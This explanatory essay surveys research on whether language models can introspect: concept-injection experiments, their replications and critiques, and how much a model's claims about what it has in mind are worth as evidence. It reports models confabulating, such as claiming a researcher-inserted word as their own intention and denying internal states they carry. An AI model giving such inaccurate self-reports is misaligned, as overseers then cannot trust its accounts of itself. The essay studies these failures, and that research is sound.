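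A positive reading is also harder to trust in a model that wasn't trained to hold a secret word, because there is no version without the secret to compare it with. The translator is usually a copy of the target, so it probably tends to pick the same words. In Hangman, gpt-oss 120B revealed "planet" more often than any other word. A translator made from it might reconstruct the request to think of a word, pick "planet" itself, and attribute that word to the target.

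A translator made from a different model would tend to guess different words, but such translators do not yet work well. When Li and colleagues had a Ministral model translate Llama's activations, its accuracy on their six standard tasks was between 0 and 20%, compared with 41 to 84% for a translator made from Llama. A safer check is to swap "planet" for "python" in the activations at "I'm thinking of a word", since the model's later answers do not depend on what a translator would have guessed.

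## Asking a model what it is thinking

A tester can find out what number a person has in mind by asking. The answer is good evidence because the number normally causes it. Someone who says 7 would have said 3 if they had been thinking of 3. A model will also name a number when asked, but it may not pick one until then. Researchers can test whether a model's reports depend on its activations by inserting a concept into those activations and then asking the model what it is thinking.

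### Describing a thought and having access to it

A model can describe its thoughts by imitating how people describe theirs. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that a model's account of how it had done some "creative" writing was not introspection. Human writers have often described their methods, so a model could produce such an account without access to its own. Comșa and Shanahan count a report as introspective if it accurately describes a state that helped cause the report.

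In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues consider this definition too weak. A model might correctly infer from its own erratic text that its temperature is high, but any reader could do the same. They therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. When they asked models about their own temperature, the models could appear to introspect by the weaker definition while failing the stricter one. In the guessing game, a model that reports a 7 would have to do better than a user who guesses 7 because it is a common favourite.

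*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) also requires that the model register its state before putting it into words. If researchers stimulate the activations for "love" and ask the model what it is thinking about, it may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because that word has become likely. The report is accurate, and the state caused it, but the model did not recognise the state until it had written the word.

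### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment, first published in 2025, avoids this problem by asking whether there is an unusual thought at all. It uses a method called concept injection:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract its average activations for other words. The remainder, v, stands for bread.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in some trials but not in others. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
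3. While the model processes the question and writes its reply, add the pattern to its activations h at one layer, so that h_new = h + αv. The number α sets the strength.
4. In control trials, ask the same question without adding anything.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last requirement matters because a model can notice a strange word in its own reply. One trial did not count because the model denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", and only then reported a thought about amphitheaters.

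Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, which covered 50 words at the layer and strength that worked best. None of the publicly released Claude models that Lindsey tested claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials. Both Opus models date from 2025, so current models may have different rates.

Most trials failed. Sometimes the model said it detected no injected thought, even though the concept affected its wording. With "ocean" injected, it replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections could make the model talk about the concept without reporting anything odd, or produce garbled text. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could check only whether the model had detected the injection and named the concept. Lindsey warns that the model may have invented the rest, such as a remark that the thought felt artificially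 placed.

The model also needed to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept. Ordinary users don't explain concept injection before asking a chatbot about its thoughts, so this lower rate of 2 in 50 is more relevant to everyday conversations.

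### Making a model claim a word it did not choose

"I picked 7 at the start" is a report about an earlier intention. Lindsey tested reports of this kind by writing one of the model's answers for it. The model was asked to read a sentence and say which word came to mind, but Lindsey filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. The user then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Opus 4.1 usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

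In other copies, Lindsey injected "bread" while the model read the sentence, before the scripted answer. The model then disowned the word less often. It sometimes claimed that it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind. Injecting an unrelated word did not have this effect, nor did injecting "bread" after the scripted answer, at the question about the accident.

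The text was identical in all these copies, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its activations from before the word appeared. A model would need this kind of access to its earlier activations to report truthfully what it had in mind at "Got it". But the result is also evidence against trusting such reports, because the model claimed as its own a word that Lindsey had written.

Lindsey suggests that the model checks whether its earlier activations had made a word likely. If so, "I meant to say that" is evidence that the word was natural for the model to say, which is weaker than evidence that the model had chosen it. A model that leans towards 7 but has not settled on a number might accept a 7 as its own choice for the same reason.

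The blogger kindgracekind objects that the injection may have changed only the later report, so the result doesn't show how a model normally judges its own words. A model could usually recognise an out-of-character word from the text alone. The blogger proposes tests that leave the activations untouched, such as adding blank spaces before a finished text to see whether the model gets worse at spotting inserted words. Another useful test would be to let the model answer freely, say with "soccer", and then remove the concept of soccer from the activations that precede the answer. If the model then called its own word an accident, that would mean it normally relies on those activations.

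### A general push towards "yes"

Adding a pattern to a model's activations could make it more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answered with "no". The injections did not increase "yes" answers.

*Introspection or entropy?* argues that this check can miss a general bias toward "yes". Suppose an injection adds 3 to the logit of "yes" for every question. If the model is almost certain that the Earth is not flat, the logit might rise from −7 to −4, which increases the probability of "yes" from 0.1% to only 1.8%. If the model is less certain that it has no injected thought, the logit might rise from −2 to 1, which increases the probability from 12% to 73%. The model would then appear to detect the injection, although both logits had risen by the same amount.

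The post therefore compares the shifts themselves in 14 models with public weights. On average, injection moved answers to the question about injected thoughts no further towards "yes" than answers to factual questions. The difference averaged 0.013 logits, though individual models differed by several logits in either direction. When the correct answer to a factual question was "yes", injection often pushed the model towards "no". The post concludes that injection mainly makes confident answers less confident. The injected concept is still active after the model writes "Yes, I detect an injected thought", and it supplies the next words.

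In another of the post's tests, the researcher injected either "oceans" or an unrelated concept, such as "masquerades", and asked the model whether it detected a thought about oceans. None of the 14 models said "yes" significantly more readily when the injected concept matched the one in the question.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found an even closer match between the two kinds of question in Llama 3.1 8B. At their strongest setting, injection shifted the model's answer to the detection question by 3.19 logits and its answers to the factual questions by 3.22. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength. A "yes" to the detection question was therefore not evidence of introspection in this model.

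The same model did much better on tasks where a general push could not help. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which sentence it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could do this only when the injection was in the first few layers. Changing a sentence's activations that early is similar to changing the sentence itself, so the model may have been noticing something odd in the text rather than in its own thinking.

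*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) is the most detailed defence of the original result. It reports that Gemma 3 27B and other models with public weights detected a moderate share of injections and gave no false alarms with several versions of the prompt. Offering the model a chance to talk about any concept it liked, or penalising it for naming one, did not remove the effect. The model was therefore not claiming to detect a thought just to talk about it.

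The researchers also tested whether detection depends on a single "yes" direction in the activations. If it did, an injection that made "yes" more likely would make it less likely when reversed. They took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported a thought both times. They then traced part of the process and found that some features in the later layers promote the answer "No" by default. Features in earlier layers that respond to an injection suppress these later features.

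This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but not the version in *Introspection or entropy?*. If any disturbance makes the model less sure of "No", then opposite disturbances can both have that effect. *Introspection or entropy?* also found that injection weakened obvious "yes" answers in a Gemma model of the same size. To settle the matter for Gemma, researchers would have to show that the features behind the default "No" respond to injections when the model is asked about injected thoughts, but not when it is asked about the shape of the Earth.

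### Detecting a thought or detecting something odd

Even a model that detects an injection may notice only that something is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding a "gaslight" condition. In these trials they left the activations unchanged, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

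Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened. They detected some injections and gave very few false alarms, but they frequently classified the gaslight trials as injections. When Singh and colleagues added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

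Singh and colleagues argue that correct answers in Lindsey's experiment do not show that a model represents its own states. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number was too large. It would detect many injections, but nobody would say that it knew its own thoughts. Singh and colleagues do not rule out introspection, however. They acknowledge that a system could monitor the content of its thoughts without knowing where they came from, as people sometimes do with a tune in their head.

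A related problem affects experiments in which models learn to predict labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier given only the input did about as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues used labels that could not be predicted from the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always giving the most common answer. The models had probably been classifying the text, much as some activation translators do.

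Larger models do not necessarily do better. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no case that met Lindsey's criteria in a search over many injection strengths and several layers. The post links this result to Lederman and Mahowald's finding that large open models can detect an anomaly without identifying its content.

Whether a model can detect only irregular thoughts matters more for the guessing game than the dispute over the word "introspection". An injected thought about bread stands out because nothing in the conversation leads to it. But if the model had picked the number 7 itself after being asked to think of a number, that thought would fit the conversation, and a model that detects only irregular thoughts would have nothing to notice. Even a perfect score on Lindsey's test would therefore not show that a model could report its own number.

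### What a year of replications found

In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of research on concept injection and repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller also tested explanations that do not involve introspection, and examined the relationship between accurate answers and models' tendency to deny having mental states because they are AIs.

Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". Other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection, and Shiller thinks they generally weaken the case for it. But the review reaches no definitive conclusion, because outsiders cannot directly examine the most plausible candidates, the leading companies' models. Shiller therefore puts the burden on researchers with special access to show that their models differ from the open ones.

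This seems the right place for the burden of proof. Opus 4.1 named the injected concept and gave no false alarms. A general push towards "yes" explains those results less easily than it explains the results for Llama 3.1 8B. But the most informative tests for Claude would compare logits across questions and include the gaslight condition with injections as a comparison, and only Anthropic can inject concepts into Claude. Failures in open models make it less likely that Claude introspects, but they don't show that it doesn't.

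### How training changes the answer

A model's denial that it has a thought can be as misleading as its claim to have one. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the version of Gemma without training as an assistant claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. The assistant version gave no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of injected thoughts at a fairly low injection strength. When the researchers removed the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. They suggest that the model learned to deny having thoughts when it learned to refuse requests.

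They also trained models on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer affirmed that the model has thoughts and internal states, which substantially increased correct detections. In another experiment, they trained a single pattern and added it to the model's activations. This raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without meaningfully increasing false alarms. So training can improve a model's reports, as well as distort them.

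A model can also deny having information that it has. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied that anything had happened, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in its middle layers. These signs faded in the last few layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection might work, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

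The model's reports still did not identify the concept precisely. With nine equally likely concepts, a perfect report would carry log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of information. The information Kulveit recovered rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, about a third of the maximum. With reports this imprecise, a tester who asked the model which number it had in mind would often get the wrong one.

### People who explain choices they did not make

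People also give false reports about their own minds. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that philosophers and psychologists still disagree about human introspection, which some consider an elaborate illusion.

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who reviewed many such failures in 1977. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. They strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but said they chose it for its quality. When asked whether its position had influenced them, almost all denied it.

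In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed that people will defend a choice they did not make. They showed participants photographs of two faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, they used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph of the other face, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants did not notice most of the swaps, and explained in detail why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Some mentioned earrings that only the rejected woman was wearing. The researchers called this choice blindness.

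Opus 4.1 did something similar when it explained why it had said "bread". But Johansson and colleagues swapped only the result of a choice, whereas Lindsey also altered the model's activations from before the response. A closer equivalent of Johansson's experiment in the guessing game would be to let a model name soccer, replace the word with "tennis" in the conversation, and ask why it had chosen tennis. Without any injection, the model usually disowned "bread". This looks better than the human result, but a random word is much easier to reject than a face about as attractive as the one chosen.

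The shoppers were wrong about why they chose their stockings, but they had still chosen them. Similarly, a model that invents a reason for picking 7 may still have picked it.

These studies do not excuse a model that falsely says "I have a number". Nisbett and Wilson distinguished the causes of a choice, which people often get wrong, from current thoughts, which they believed people can usually report. Choice blindness shows that people can also be wrong about which of two things they chose a few seconds ago. But those people had made a choice, and the experimenters had seen them make it, whereas a model may claim to have made a choice when it has not.

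### What "I have a number" and "I never had one" are worth

The value of a report depends on how much more often a model gives it when it is true. Suppose a model says "I have a number" in 99% of the games in which it has one and 97% of those in which it doesn't. If a tester initially thinks the two equally likely, hearing the claim raises the chance that the model has a number from 50% to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.97) ≈ 50.5%.

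These rates are invented, but the real rates in ordinary guessing games are probably closer to them than to rates that would make "Got it" useful evidence. "Got it" is the expected reply whether or not the model has chosen something.

Opus 4.1's reports of injected concepts were stronger evidence. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If it correctly reports 20% of injections, a "yes" raises the probability of an injection from 50% to at least 87% (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.03)). A "no" lowers it only to about 45%, because the model misses most injections. But the model had been told about the experiment and asked to look for a thought that did not belong, so we can't assume these figures also apply to its reports of a number it might have chosen for itself.

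A model's claim that it never had a word or number in mind can be false, though it may sound more trustworthy because it is an admission. The three chatbots that said they had no Hangman word had been asked to admit it, and Gemini's reasoning summary showed that it had picked one. A model trained to deny having thoughts may also say it never had a number when it does have one.

A model's answer may even repeat what people have written about older models. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI which model they were, without the background instructions that normally tell them. They identified their family, such as Claude, but not their version. Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own capabilities, although they belong to different tiers. Variengien suggests that models' descriptions of themselves may come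 more from text about earlier models than from their own behaviour. A current model might likewise say that it cannot keep a number between messages, which was true of most earlier models, even though its retained reasoning contains the number 7.

Changing what a model says about itself also doesn't necessarily change what it does. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of four models as they answered questionnaires about risk and as they took risks in a task. Largely separate directions controlled the models' answers and their behavior. Similarly, training a model to say "I have a number", or to stop saying it, might not change its ability to keep one.

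A tester can measure how far to trust a particular model by playing games in which the truth is known. The model's private notes contain a number in half of the games and only the rules in the other half. If the model says it has a number in 95% of the first group and 10% of the second, its claim raises the probability that it has one from 50% to about 90%. The tester should repeat the games with a question that invites a denial, because a model that agrees with whatever the user suggests would otherwise look honest.

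This would show only that the model can report a number written in its notes. To test for an unwritten number, the tester would have to swap the number in the activations at "Got it" and check whether the model's report and its answers to indirect questions both change to match. If only the report changes, the model is reporting a number that it does not use to answer the indirect questions.
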